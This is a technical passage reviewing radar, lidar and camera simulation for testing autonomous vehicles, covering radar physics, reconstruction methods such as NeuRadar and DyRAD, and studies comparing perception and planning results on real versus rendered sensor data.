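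Fog is somewhat easier to represent. NeuRAD normally describes a scene by the distance from each point to the nearest surface, which doesn't suit fog because fog has no surface. When its developers used a density at each point instead, average PSNR changed only from 27.26 to 27.37 dB, so they suggest using density for scenes dominated by fog or transparent objects. They did not report separate results for foggy drives.

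Published results often come from easier conditions, such as the dry daytime drives in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*. Embacher and colleagues included night scenes but left harsh weather to future work. Generative world models such as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) can add rain or snow to camera images. But if the lidar data still come from a reconstruction of a dry scene, a driving system that combines both sensors receives conflicting data about whether the road is wet.

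## Simulating radar

The danger of a cut-in depends largely on closing speed. Radar measures that speed in a single reading, while most cameras and lidars require comparing frames. Most reconstruction systems still leave out radar. NeuRAD and SplatAD, for example, render only camera and lidar data. Developers can't simply add radar to the same renderer because radio waves reflect very differently from light.

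### From a chirp to a tracked car

Automotive radars typically work at around 77 GHz and transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from distance R returns after 2R/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, so the difference between the outgoing and incoming frequencies gives the distance. If the chirp rises by 10 MHz every microsecond, the echo from a car 50 m away returns after 0.33 microseconds, at a frequency 3.3 MHz below the outgoing signal. A Fourier transform separates the overlapping echoes by this frequency difference and sorts them into range bins.

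To measure speed, the radar sends many chirps and compares the phase of an echo from one to the next. This gives only the radial velocity, the part of the motion along the line of sight. Phase repeats after a full cycle, so the radar misreads speeds above a limit. With a wavelength of 3.9 mm and 50 microseconds between chirps, the limit is 19.5 m/s in either direction. An oncoming car closing at 25 m/s first appears to recede at 14 m/s, and the radar's software has to resolve the ambiguity.

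A radar estimates an object's angle from small phase differences between the signals at several antennas. *DART* (Huang, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the angular resolution of compact radars as around 15 degrees, compared with 0.01 degrees for a camera. At a distance of 50 m, 15 degrees spans 13 m, which is more than three motorway lanes.

After these steps the radar holds a grid of echo power by range, angle and radial velocity. Detection software compares each cell with its neighbours and keeps those that are much stronger than their surroundings, which leaves a sparse list of detections. Tracking software links the detections over time into objects with a position and speed. Developers can simulate the signal, the detections or the tracked objects, but a simulation that starts with tracked objects does not test how the radar's own software handles a weak or confusing echo.

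### How echo power falls with distance

The radar equation gives the power received from a small object:

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

P_t is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain, λ the wavelength and R the distance to the object. The radar cross-section σ, in square metres, measures how strongly the object reflects back towards the radar. R is raised to the fourth power because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and the echo spreads out again on the way back.

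A radar that transmits 10 milliwatts with a gain of 100 receives about 1.2 picowatts from a car with a cross-section of 10 m² at 50 m, and 0.077 picowatts at 100 m. Doubling the distance divides the received power by 16. At 100 m the car's echo is as weak as that of a pedestrian with a cross-section of 0.6 m² at 50 m.

By the same equation, if a simulation sets a car's σ to twice its real value, a radar with a fixed detection threshold detects the car from 19% farther away, for example at 178 m instead of 150 m. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the vehicle under test gets 1.4 seconds more warning in simulation than it would on the road.

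### Why methods made for light fall short

σ is hard to get right because it changes with the viewing angle. At a wavelength of a few millimetres, a car door or a crash barrier is smooth enough to act as a mirror. It returns a strong echo when the radar faces it square-on, but if it turns by a few degrees, most of the power goes elsewhere. In one of Huang and colleagues' scans, a metal filing cabinet looked only weakly reflective even though it blocked the waves completely. A car changing lanes turns by a few degrees, so its echo can change sharply during the manoeuvre under test.

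Materials also affect radar and cameras differently. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *RadarSim* that glass is opaque to radar, but plastic bodywork and thin walls let it through. A scene fitted to camera images therefore has some surfaces in the wrong place for radar. For example, it has a car's surface at the plastic bumper, while the radar echo comes from the metal beam behind it.

A radar wave can bounce off a car and then a crash barrier before returning to the radar. The longer path can produce a ghost target, a detection beyond the barrier where there is no car. The rendering calculations used for cameras and lidar follow each ray only to the surfaces along it, so they leave out these further bounces. Software that fits a scene to the log may therefore reconstruct a ghost as a faint object behind the barrier, much as it can turn a tail light's reflection on a wet road into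 a second light.

Echoes that fall into the same cell also interfere. At 77 GHz, moving one of two reflectors about 1 mm closer to the radar changes its round trip by half a wavelength, so echoes that reinforced each other can cancel instead. Logs don't record a moving car's position to the millimetre, so a simulator can at best reproduce how much the echo's strength typically fluctuates, not its strength in a given frame. *NeuRadar* (Rafidashti, Lan and colleagues, 2025) notes that slight changes in the position of the sensor or another road user can produce markedly different detections from the same scene.

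### Ray tracing with material data

Physics-based simulators trace radar waves through a 3D model and calculate each reflection from the shape, roughness and electrical properties of the surface. They can follow a wave through several bounces, so they produce ghosts by the same mechanism as a real radar, and they can simulate traffic that has been edited from the recording. But they need data that a driving log doesn't contain. *RF4D* (2025) adds that these simulators are hard to transfer to another radar because they depend on the radar's hardware and waveform specifications, and that they often miss how a real object's reflection changes with viewing angle.

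*VIVID* (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023) describes a German-Japanese project that tackled the data problem. The partners split the simulation into the surroundings, wave propagation and the sensor, so that they could check simple effects in a laboratory before testing the whole model on a vehicle. They built an open database of material properties at the wavelengths used by cameras, lidars and radars, and proposed adding such properties to ASAM's standards through OpenMATERIAL. They also passed ray-tracing results from the Japanese propagation model to the German radar model, which showed that two organisations can divide the work without sharing a whole simulator.

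Another option is to estimate the materials from the radar recording. In *3D Point Splatting for mmWave Radar Novel View Synthesis*, Armouti, Gao and Nandakumar (2026) start with 20,000 points from a lidar scan, initially treat each one as concrete, and then adjust six properties per point, including roughness and thickness, to fit the recording. On six outdoor scenes, the correlation between simulated and real range-angle images averaged 0.587, where 1 is perfect. That was about 1.3 times the score of the ray tracer mmIR, and fitting took 3 minutes per scene instead of 78.

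The method keeps the phase of each echo, so echoes can cancel or reinforce each other as they do in reality. However, it models only one bounce, so it cannot produce ghosts, the false objects that appear when a signal bounces more than once. The experiments also covered distances of only about 15 m, which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels in half a second.

### Statistical models of detections

A statistical model draws detections from a probability distribution fitted to recordings, without simulating radio waves. For a car, it may place detections around a few strongly reflecting points and along the flat sides. Such models run quickly and, unlike a perfect object list, include random misses. Rafidashti and colleagues consider them useful for single objects but too simplified for complex traffic scenes. For instance, a model fitted to cars on an open test track has no basis for placing a ghost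 detection behind a crash barrier.

A radar model also needs to reproduce how missed detections are correlated from one frame to the next. Suppose a radar detects a car in 80% of frames. If the model treats frames as independent, the chance that it misses the car in any given five consecutive frames is about 1 in 3,000. A real car at an unfavourable angle may stay undetected for all five frames because the angle hardly changes between them. The model can therefore match the average detection rate and still almost never produce the long gap that makes a tracker drop the car.

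Newer models learn to generate radar detections from other data, as *RadarGen* (2025) does from camera images. Chen and colleagues judge that generative radar models are fast and realistic but far less accurate than methods that combine measurements of the actual scene. Generative models are better suited to tests that need plausible radar data than to tests that need to reproduce a particular street.

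### Reconstruction from raw signals

Learned reconstruction fits a scene to radar recordings, much as a NeRF fits one to images. *Radar Fields* (Borts, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses one network to learn where objects are and another to learn how strongly they reflect in each direction. The radar equation then turns the networks' outputs into a predicted signal. The team collected recordings in Switzerland with a customised 360-degree Navtech radar mounted on a test car. They selected 15 sequences of 10 to 23 seconds at speeds of 5 to 30 km/h, including some at night and in fog.

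Radar Fields withheld a continuous 20% of the frames in each sequence. On the six scenes with published scores, its PSNR was 20.1 to 21.5 dB, compared with 17.9 to 19.7 dB for a conventional map built from the radar data. In fog, the Chamfer distance between the recovered shapes and the reference was 0.38 m for Radar Fields and 0.80 m for a lidar-based NeRF. The signal model assumes that objects stand still, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would simulate moving traffic.

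DART works with the small, cheap type of radar and gets around its poor angular resolution by using velocity. When the radar moves past a stationary scene, each point's radial velocity depends on its angle from the direction of travel. At 1 m/s, a wall straight ahead approaches at 1 m/s and one 60 degrees to the side at 0.5 m/s. For one direction, the predicted strength of an echo is

C = g · s · Π t² / r²

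where g is the antenna gain, s the share of the wave that the point reflects, r its distance, and t the share that each nearer point lets through. Squaring t accounts for the return journey. C is an amplitude, and power is its square, which gives the fourth power of distance in the radar equation.

Huang and colleagues recorded 12 walks of 5 to 15 minutes with a handheld rig, mostly in and around buildings, and tested on the last fifth of each. They scored the results with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images and equals 1 for a perfect match. DART scored 0.636, reusing the nearest recorded radar frame scored 0.468, and a ray tracer that took shapes from lidar and gave every surface the same reflectance scored 0.463. Accurate shapes are evidently of little use to a radar simulator without information about materials.

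Inferring a point's direction from its radial velocity fails in traffic, because the velocity also depends on the point's own motion. RadarSim, a successor to DART, also requires a static scene. It takes its initial geometry from camera images and then corrects it for radar.

### One scene for camera, lidar and radar

NeuRadar extends NeuRAD to simulate the detections that a production radar outputs. It sends simulated radar rays into the same learned scene that produces the images and lidar points, and finds the distance at which each ray meets a surface. Real detections often lie away from any visible surface, so a neural network that considers all the rays together shifts each point and estimates the probability that the radar would output it. One version always gives the same output for a given position, while a second also learns how far each detection scatters and draws a new random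 set each time. The draws are independent, so this second version doesn't model the long gaps in detections when a car stays at an unfavourable angle.

Rafidashti and colleagues tested both versions on ten sequences from the Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD) and ten from View-of-Delft, withholding every second frame. The baseline simply placed detections where the rays met a surface. Lower scores are better:

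| Measure | Dataset | Baseline | Fixed output | Random output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | ZOD | 5.54 | 4.44 | 4.30 |
| Chamfer distance | View-of-Delft | 4.70 | 3.79 | 3.39 |
| Earth mover's distance | ZOD | 5.85 | 5.14 | 5.35 |
| Earth mover's distance | View-of-Delft | 4.97 | 3.89 | 3.73 |

The earth mover's distance measures how far points have to move to turn one cloud into the other. Both versions beat the baseline, but the random one was not better on every measure.

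A good score on recorded positions can be misleading. An earlier design predicted detections without using the distances from the learned scene, and its output looked reasonable on the recorded path. But when the researchers moved the vehicle 2 m, the detections moved with it and no longer fitted the street, because the network had memorised the recordings. For the final design, the team showed images of a 3 m sideways shift but had no real detections to compare them with.

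NeuRadar doesn't output echo strength or radial velocity, the measurement that makes radar most useful when another vehicle cuts in. Because it is based on NeRFs, it also models mainly visible surfaces and makes little use of radar's ability to detect objects hidden from the camera.

### Adding velocity to moving traffic

*DyRAD* (2026) describes the first reconstruction method to simulate radial velocity in moving traffic. It represents the street and vehicles as points that reflect radar waves. Points on a vehicle follow its track, and the renderer calculates their radial velocity from that track and the ego vehicle's motion. It also simulates the wrap-around in radial velocity at high speeds. If an engineer makes another car cut in more sharply, the simulated velocity changes accordingly.

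A real radar smears the echo of even a tiny reflector across several cells. Because of this smear, earlier methods could reconstruct the object as too wide. DyRAD calculates the smear from the radar's signal processing and keeps it fixed during fitting. Engineers can then substitute a different smear to simulate finer processing of the same scene, although the published test used two processing settings for one physical radar.

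The main test used ten 60-frame sequences from RADIal, a dataset with raw radar signals, with every fifth frame withheld. In the table below, the hit rate is the share of vehicles with at least one real detection that also had a simulated one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether individual detections match in position, velocity and power.

| Method | PSNR | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadarSplat | 23.56 dB | 3.6% | 0.073 |
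| Radar Fields | 23.13 dB | 26.9% | 0.016 |
| DyRAD, all points static | 25.67 dB | 7.0% | 0.123 |
| DyRAD | 25.88 dB | 90.7% | 0.179 |

RadarSplat and Radar Fields were built for static scenes and do not predict velocity, so the researchers added velocities by assuming that nothing in the scene moved. The comparison with DyRAD's own static version is fairer, and it still shows a large gain from tracking the vehicles. But with an F1 of 0.179, most detections still don't match the real ones. DyRAD usually places at least one detection on the right car, but a tracker would receive different points from those the real radar supplied.

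In five synthetic scenes with known answers, the researchers also moved the radar up to 3.5 m sideways or turned it by up to 10 degrees. The hit rate averaged 74.6%. DyRAD placed detections on an average of 4.9 vehicles that had none in the reference, compared with 3.4 for RadarSplat. In a safety test, these extra detections could reveal a car that the real radar would miss. DyRAD does not model multiple bounces or the random fluctuations caused by interference, so its scenes lack some of the false targets that a real tracker has to reject.

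### What public datasets leave out

Developers of these methods have little radar data to work with. According to Rafidashti and colleagues, PandaSet, Argoverse and KITTI-360 contain no radar detections, and the detections in nuScenes are too sparse for this purpose. ZOD had no radar data either until the NeuRadar team released detections from a Continental radar. Armouti and colleagues note that most large radar datasets remain proprietary.

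A radar reports a detection only when an echo exceeds a threshold, so the detections contain no record of weaker echoes. A model fitted to detections cannot distinguish a car whose echo is just below the threshold from an empty lane, or predict what a more sensitive radar would report. If simulated and real detections differ, engineers cannot tell whether the error lies in the simulated scene, the simulated reflections or the imitation of the supplier's software.

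The radar's settings can also change during a drive. The radar in ZOD has a maximum range of 102 m below about 60 km/h, 178.5 m at medium speeds and 250 m above about 110 km/h. If a simulated vehicle brakes from motorway speed to 50 km/h where the recorded vehicle did not, the real radar would have switched to its 102 m mode, which the log does not contain.

Chen and colleagues list five earlier datasets that combine camera images with raw radar data, including RADIal and ColoRadar. In four of them, the viewing direction hardly varies, so they provide little evidence of how an object's echo changes when the radar is on another side of it.

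### Measuring the gap at each level

DyRAD's results show why comparing signals alone is not enough. Treating all points as static lowered PSNR by only 0.21 dB, but the hit rate fell from 90.7% to 7.0%. Most of a radar grid is noise, so a simulator can score well on the whole grid while losing nearly every vehicle.

Detection scores can also miss errors in velocity. Fitting DyRAD without velocity data left the hit rate almost unchanged but raised the error in the vehicles' velocity from 0.73 to 1.84 bins. A tracker that relies on radial velocity would then get a worse estimate of how quickly another car is approaching.

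Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, extended the comparison to tracking. They evaluated idealised, data-driven and ray-tracing radar models, both directly and by their effect on software that tracks several objects. The tracking result is more relevant to safety testing, because a tracker can keep following a car after one missed detection but may lose it after several. The result also depends on the tracker, so a radar model that works with one release of the tracking software must be checked again when that software changes.

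Few studies connect the levels. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies across all sensors, and only 61 reported measures from more than one of four categories: sensor and perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

### Testing a vehicle whose sensors must agree

If the simulator supplies a perfect radar object list, a passed cut-in test doesn't show how well the driving system handles its radar losing the other car for half a second or reporting an object that isn't there. If the radar is missing altogether, the software may treat it as a failed sensor and switch to more cautious driving, so the test covers that fallback mode. Disabling this response lets the test run in normal mode, but the software is then no longer the version that will carry passengers. A team can still use either set-up to test planning or camera perception, provided it doesn't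 present the result as a test of the complete vehicle.

If a simulator renders new images but replays the recorded radar data, the radar data has the same flaw as log replay, because it does not respond to the simulated vehicle's actions. When the simulated vehicle brakes where the recorded one did not, the radar data still describes the original drive and no longer matches the images.

Sensor fusion software combines the sensors' measurements and typically checks whether a radar detection and a camera object agree closely enough to be the same car. If they don't, the software may treat them as two cars and brake for the one that doesn't exist, or discard the radar detection and lose its speed measurement. Either error can decide the test's outcome, even if the simulated images and radar data are each realistic on their own. A disagreement that the real sensors would not have had is therefore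 a simulator fault.

Perfect agreement between simulated sensors is also unrealistic. In heavy spray, a camera may fail to detect a car that the radar still detects, and a metal bridge joint may produce a strong radar echo where the camera image shows only road. Fusion software has to resolve such conflicts, and a simulator that derives all its sensor data from one list of true positions doesn't test whether it can.

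Simulating the sensors from one shared scene, as NeuRadar does, reduces accidental disagreement between them, but if the scene puts a car 2 m too far away, the camera, lidar and radar can all repeat the error. Engineers therefore need to compare the simulated sensor data with the recording as well as between sensors. One way is to run the fusion software on a log and on its simulated copy, then compare how often it matches radar detections to camera or lidar objects and how far apart the matched positions and speeds are.

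## Comparing simulated and recorded sensor data

Engineers get their most controlled evidence about a sensor simulator by comparing its output with recorded frames that were withheld when building the simulation. The road, traffic, weather and sensor position are the same in both versions, so any difference comes from the simulator or from errors in the log's calibration and object tracks. Engineers can compare the pixels and lidar points directly, or compare a driving system's outputs on the two versions. These two methods often produce different results.

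### Scores for images and point clouds

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference in brightness between two images, averaged over all pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the highest possible brightness value. A PSNR of 28.51 dB corresponds to a typical error of 3.8% of the brightness range, and 24.61 dB to 5.9%. Every pixel counts equally, so errors in small objects barely affect PSNR. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall covers 1,000 of the two million pixels in a full-HD image. If all 1,000 were wrong by 30% of the brightness range, the PSNR of an image at 28.51 dB would fall by only 0.13 dB.

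SSIM (structural similarity) compares small patches of the two images by their average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark. It matches human judgement better than PSNR does, but like PSNR it is an average over the whole image, so large areas of sky and asphalt dominate the score.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a neural network trained on photographs and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS responds to blur that barely changes PSNR. However, a driving system uses different features, so it can still produce different detections from two images with a low LPIPS score.

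For FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares sets of images instead of matched pairs, software extracts a list of features from every image, then calculates

FID = |m_r − m_s|² + tr(S_r + S_s − 2(S_r S_s)^½)

where m_r and m_s are the average features of the real and simulated sets, S_r and S_s are their covariance matrices, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. A renderer can leave out one particular car and still get a good FID if its images look normal as a set.

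For lidar, a common form of the Chamfer distance between point clouds A and B is

CD = (1/|A|) Σ_a min_b |a − b|² + (1/|B|) Σ_b min_a |a − b|²

Some papers calculate the Chamfer distance without squaring the distances between points, or add them without averaging, so their values are not comparable. Squaring gives stray points a large influence. In a cloud of 1,000 points, one point 50 m from everything else adds as much as an error of 1.6 m on every point. The Chamfer distance also does not account for which laser pulse produced each point, so developers also report the distance error along each ray.

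Lindström's thesis shows that an image with a better score can be worse for a safety test. A detector missed a blurred pedestrian in a NeuRAD rendering with a PSNR of 28.51 dB. Lindström also shifted the colours of the real image, which lowered its PSNR to 24.61 dB, but the detector still found the pedestrian. The colour-shifted image had almost two and a half times the squared error of the rendering, but the error was spread evenly and left every outline intact. A single chosen image can't show how often this happens.

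### Equal accuracy, different errors

Running a perception model on both versions of a frame gives two more useful measures. Performance drop is the fall in the model's accuracy, usually as a share of its accuracy on real data:

drop = (score on real data − score on simulated data) / score on real data

Detection agreement measures how many of the model's detections are the same on both versions, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a detector processes a real motorway image and its rendered copy:

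| Road user | Real image | Rendered image |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Detected | Detected |
| Lorry behind it | Detected | Detected |
| Car cutting in | Detected | Missed |
| Motorcycle | Missed | Detected |

The detector finds three of the four road users in both the real and the rendered image, so the performance drop is zero. But it finds only two of the same road users in both images, an agreement of 67%. In a cut-in test, the simulated vehicle might hit a car that the real vehicle would have detected.

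Papers use different rules for when two detections match, so agreement scores of 0.78 in one paper and 78 in another do not mean the same thing.

### Four perception models on real and rendered images

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* was the first large study of this kind on driving data. The team fitted NeuRAD to 111 of the 150 validation drives in nuScenes, leaving out those at night or in rain. They then rendered the frames withheld from fitting and ran three camera-based object detectors on the real and rendered versions. FCOS3D processes one image at a time, while PETR and BEVFormer combine images from all six cameras. The team also ran MapTRv2, which maps lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings.

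The team tested MapTRv2 twice because the usual nuScenes split has training and validation drives on the same streets. The second test used 154 drives from places absent from the training data. Accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 100. For the detectors, agreement is the average of two nuScenes detection scores, each computed by treating one set of detections as the true answers and scoring the other against it.

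| Model | mAP, real | mAP, rendered | Drop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2, usual split | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16.3% | 71.8 |
| MapTRv2, new places | 26.6 | 23.2 | 12.8% | 67.1 |

PETR and BEVFormer are equally accurate on real images, but an engineer who tested them only on rendered images would conclude that BEVFormer was far better. The gap between real and rendered results is therefore specific to each combination of renderer and model.

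Most of the drop in performance came from missed objects and false detections. The nuScenes detection score, half of which measures the accuracy of position, size, heading and speed, fell by much less than mAP. MapTRv2's performance dropped less than the detectors' did, probably because NeuRAD renders roads better than traffic.

Agreement also declined with distance, but the study only evaluated objects within 30 to 50 m of the vehicle, depending on object type. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s covers 50 m in 1.7 seconds, so a motorway test depends on detections much further away, which the study did not cover.

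The team tested, drive by drive, which of four image scores predict agreement for BEVFormer. All four correlated with agreement, LPIPS and FID most strongly and with the fewest outliers. The team suggests using FID to judge how far a simulated vehicle can leave the recorded path before agreement becomes too low. That is a reasonable first filter, but the relationship comes from one detector and one renderer.

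### Moving the cameras sideways

The team also shifted the vehicle 1 and 2 m to either side. They checked by hand that this did not put the cameras inside another car or a wall, and 14 drives passed. All the models in this test had received extra training on images with NeRF-like flaws.

| Sideways shift | FID | BEVFormer agreement | PETR agreement | FCOS3D agreement | MapTRv2 mAP, usual split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
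| None | 52.0 | 77.4 | 71.3 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| 1 m | 77.0 | 68.3 | 63.5 | 42.6 | 51.5 |
| 2 m | 95.7 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 39.6 |

The team had no real images from the shifted positions, so it moved the original detections and labels to match. Part of the decline would therefore occur even if the simulated images were perfect, because a car that is visible from one lane may be half hidden from the next.

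Some of the loss also comes from patterns the models learned in training. When a 2 m shift put the vehicle across the road's edge, MapTRv2 still drew the boundary beside the vehicle, where it would be in nearly all its training data. In a related test with the cameras turned by 90 degrees, MapTRv2 scored 5.2 on the new places. After training on rendered views from turned cameras, it scored 17.3, and its score on ordinary real images rose from 26.6 to 27.5. Because more varied training recovered part of the loss, poor rendering can't be the only cause.

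### Training perception models on rendering errors

Developers can train the perception model to cope with the renderer's flaws instead of improving the renderer. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* compares three ways to do this. The simplest adds ordinary distortions to real images, such as noise, blur, colour changes and lower resolution. Another replaces some training images with NeuRAD renderings, which were available for about 16% of the training set. The third uses an image-translation network, trained on those renderings and the matching real images, to add NeRF-like flaws to real images from all 750 training drives.

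Each cell gives mAP on real images, then on rendered ones:

| Model | No added images | Ordinary distortions | Rendered images | Translated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 / 13.5 | 32.5 / 13.5 | 31.2 / 23.5 | 32.5 / 24.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 / 20.2 | 34.0 / 20.4 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 31.4 / 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 / 29.1 | 38.9 / 31.0 | 38.5 / 31.7 | 37.5 / 33.0 |
| MapTRv2, usual split | 64.5 / 54.0 | 65.1 / 55.2 | 64.9 / 56.0 | 62.5 / 56.8 |
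| MapTRv2, new places | 26.6 / 23.2 | 26.5 / 23.8 | 26.9 / 24.6 | 25.2 / 24.3 |

Training with ordinary image distortions barely improved how FCOS3D and PETR performed on rendered images. Training with renderings or translated images improved every model. Agreement between detections on real and rendered images also rose, from 55.4 to 70.7 for PETR with renderings and from 76.6 to 80.7 for BEVFormer with translated images.

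Further training on renderings did not lower BEVFormer's or MapTRv2's scores on real images, but PETR's score fell from 38.6 to 35.1, and to 31.4 with translated images. Flaws in the renderings may not be the only cause, because PETR also lost 4.6 points when trained with ordinary distortions. The team trained the comparison model at a learning rate 2,000 times lower, which left it practically unchanged, so further training at the higher rate might have harmed PETR regardless of the images used.

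### Is it still the same system?

This training changes the system under test. That is a decisive objection if the developer uses the adapted model only in the simulator and puts the original in the car, because the simulation then tests software that the car doesn't run.

If the adapted model also goes into the car, the simulation tests the right software, but the training may have made that software worse. For instance, a model that has learned to accept a smear as a pedestrian might brake for spray. Checking average accuracy on real images is necessary but, like finding a zero performance drop, not sufficient, because similar averages can result from different errors. BEVFormer's scores of 38.4 and 38.5 could reflect different missed cars. The developer would have to run the old and new models on the same real logs and examine each detection that changed.

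Training a model on NeuRAD images also makes the simulator a less independent test of that model. High agreement on these images may reflect that the model has learned one renderer's flaws, and the benefit could shrink when the developer changes renderer. Lindström accepts that the effect has to be established for each combination of renderer and model. Keeping some drives, and preferably a second renderer, out of the training would give a fairer test.

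Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use only scenes where agreement between simulated and recorded data is already high. This avoids the objection but removes hard scenes, such as crowded crossings with blurred pedestrians, from the test programme.

### Which lidar errors change the plan

*Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to planning. The Waabi team recorded twenty 20-second drives on a Californian motorway with three lidars, rebuilt each one in simulation, and ran the same driving system on the real and simulated point clouds. The system detected vehicles, predicted their movements and planned a path five seconds ahead. The tests were open-loop, so the traffic stayed the same in the real and simulated versions.

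To find out which errors mattered, the team used the real recording to correct one type of error at a time. For example, they inserted the real lidar's second echoes into the simulated point cloud, or replaced simulated distances with measured ones. They also switched off parts of the simulator.

| Version of the simulated lidar | Detection agreement (0 to 1) | Distance between plans at 5 s |
|---|---|---|
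| Standard simulator | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Other vehicles frozen during each sweep | 0.49 | 4.62 m |
| Hand-made vehicle models instead of reconstructed ones | 0.68 | 3.41 m |
| Real second echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| Points without a real counterpart removed | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
| Distances replaced with real ones | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
| Points removed and distances replaced | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Holding other vehicles still during a lidar sweep degraded the results most, because it misplaces most of the points on a fast car. Leaving out the ego vehicle's movement had almost no effect, but the driving system tested takes lidar data already corrected for that movement. A system that uses raw points might respond differently.

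Second echoes made up only about 5% of the points, but adding them brought the plans half a metre closer. NeuRAD leaves these echoes out. Removing unreturned pulses helped only when the distances were also corrected. Because these corrections require the real point cloud, they show how much a better simulator could gain but don't show how to build it.

The study's four-vehicle table also contains a real example of this problem. Removing the unreturned points reduced the difference in average precision between real and simulated data from 0.047 to 0.035, an apparent improvement, but detection agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.75. Another combination of corrections increased the difference in average precision but raised agreement to 0.83.

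Agreement is also an imperfect guide to planning. Mixing hand-made and reconstructed vehicles lowered agreement to 0.72 but slightly reduced the distance between the plans, to 3.06 m. Manivasagam and colleagues suspect that the mixture improved the few vehicles directly ahead or behind, which affect the planner most.

### Race cars in real and simulated point clouds

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, used driverless race cars to remove a common weakness of earlier comparisons, in which the real and simulated datasets contained different traffic. The cars had recorded lidar data and satellite positions on an oval track in Las Vegas, at up to 70 m/s. The Munich team replayed the same positions in a simulator built on the Unity game engine, with models of the same cars and track. They then trained lidar detectors on 4,000 point clouds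 of each kind, five times each. Average precision for the better detector, PointRCNN, was:

| | Tested on real data | Tested on simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| Trained on simulated data | 38.2% | 96.8% |

Huch and colleagues concentrate on the left column, where training in simulation lowered the score by almost 14 points. The top row matters more for safety testing because it covers the detector trained on real data, which is what a developer would put in a car. That detector scored 10.5 points higher in the simulator than on the real recordings. Simulated tests would therefore give false confidence in it, even with identical traffic.

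The simulated cars were easier to detect because they had more points, an average of 251 compared with 219, and less noise. Beyond 67 m, the real cars were scattered points with hardly any recognisable shape, while the simulated cars still had a clear shape. Errors in the labels for the real data, which were most frequent at long range, probably exaggerate the difference.

Adding random noise of 2 cm to the simulated distances raised the simulation-trained detector's score on real data from 38.2% to 41.6%. Deleting a random 20% of the points did not improve the score, perhaps because a real lidar loses points in particular places, such as on dark tyres. The Chamfer distance was misleading here, improving more with the deletion than with the noise because deleting points also removed outliers. The earth mover's distance ranked the versions in the same order as the detectors' scores did.

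### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Large comparisons remain scarce, but newer ones make the link between image quality and driving less clear. *SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waabi simulator that stores a scene in small cubes and renders both camera and lidar data. On 187 motorway recordings, SaLF reached a detection agreement of 0.78, against 0.74 for UniSim, and the end points of the five-second plans were 16% closer to those from real data. On the PandaSet drives, however, SaLF had a worse LPIPS than UniSim, at 0.344 to 0.373 depending on its size, against 0.288. Its median lidar error was also larger, at 11 to 14 cm against 10 cm. Because the two results come from different datasets, they don't refute the correlation found for BEVFormer, but they give reason for caution about choosing a simulator by LPIPS.

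In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, a planner trained on real data also had to mark the road, walkways and vehicles around it. The overlap between its output and the correct areas fell from 46.0% on real views to 37.6% on rendered ones. The rendered views came from a later stage of the benchmark, so the fall may be partly due to harder positions. *RealEngine* (2025) reports planning scores about 1% apart on real and simulated data, though errors can cancel out in an average score.

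A model may produce the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy for different reasons. A steering network, for example, might choose the same angle for both by following the lane boundaries in the real image and a background pattern in the synthetic one. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested for this by searching for the smallest change to an image that shifts a model's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change most form a map of the evidence the model relied on. They made these maps for real photographs and their synthetic counterparts, using one steering model and two that mark the drivable area and the lane lines.

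On 60 image pairs from scenes the image generators had not trained on, agreement between outputs was almost unrelated to agreement between maps, with rank correlations from −0.07 to −0.02. This matters for edited scenes because, if a model gets the right answer from the wrong part of the picture, moving one car may make its outputs disagree, even if they agreed on every withheld frame.

The result may not carry over to reconstructed scenes, because Safaei and colleagues used images from diffusion models, and even the best generator reached only 16.7 dB against its targets. For two of the three models, the ranking of the generators also changed with a second way of finding the evidence. The method is better suited to picking out suspicious frames for inspection than to grading simulators.

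### Checking against reference measurements

All these comparisons assume the recording is correct, but recordings contain errors. In the race-car data, the satellite positions and lidar had no common clock, and in one frame the label was about 0.8 m from the car's lidar points. At 70 m/s, a timing error of 11 ms is enough to cause that offset.

Engineers can use independent reference measurements to tell whether a disagreement between simulated and recorded data comes from the virtual scene, the simulated sensor or the real one. They can survey the test site with a precise laser scanner, fit both cars with accurate positioning equipment, and set up panels of known size and reflectance. They also need to record the same target many times, because a real lidar pointed at a fixed panel measures slightly different distances in each sweep. Unless they know how much these distances normally vary,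 they cannot tell whether a 3 cm difference is a fault.

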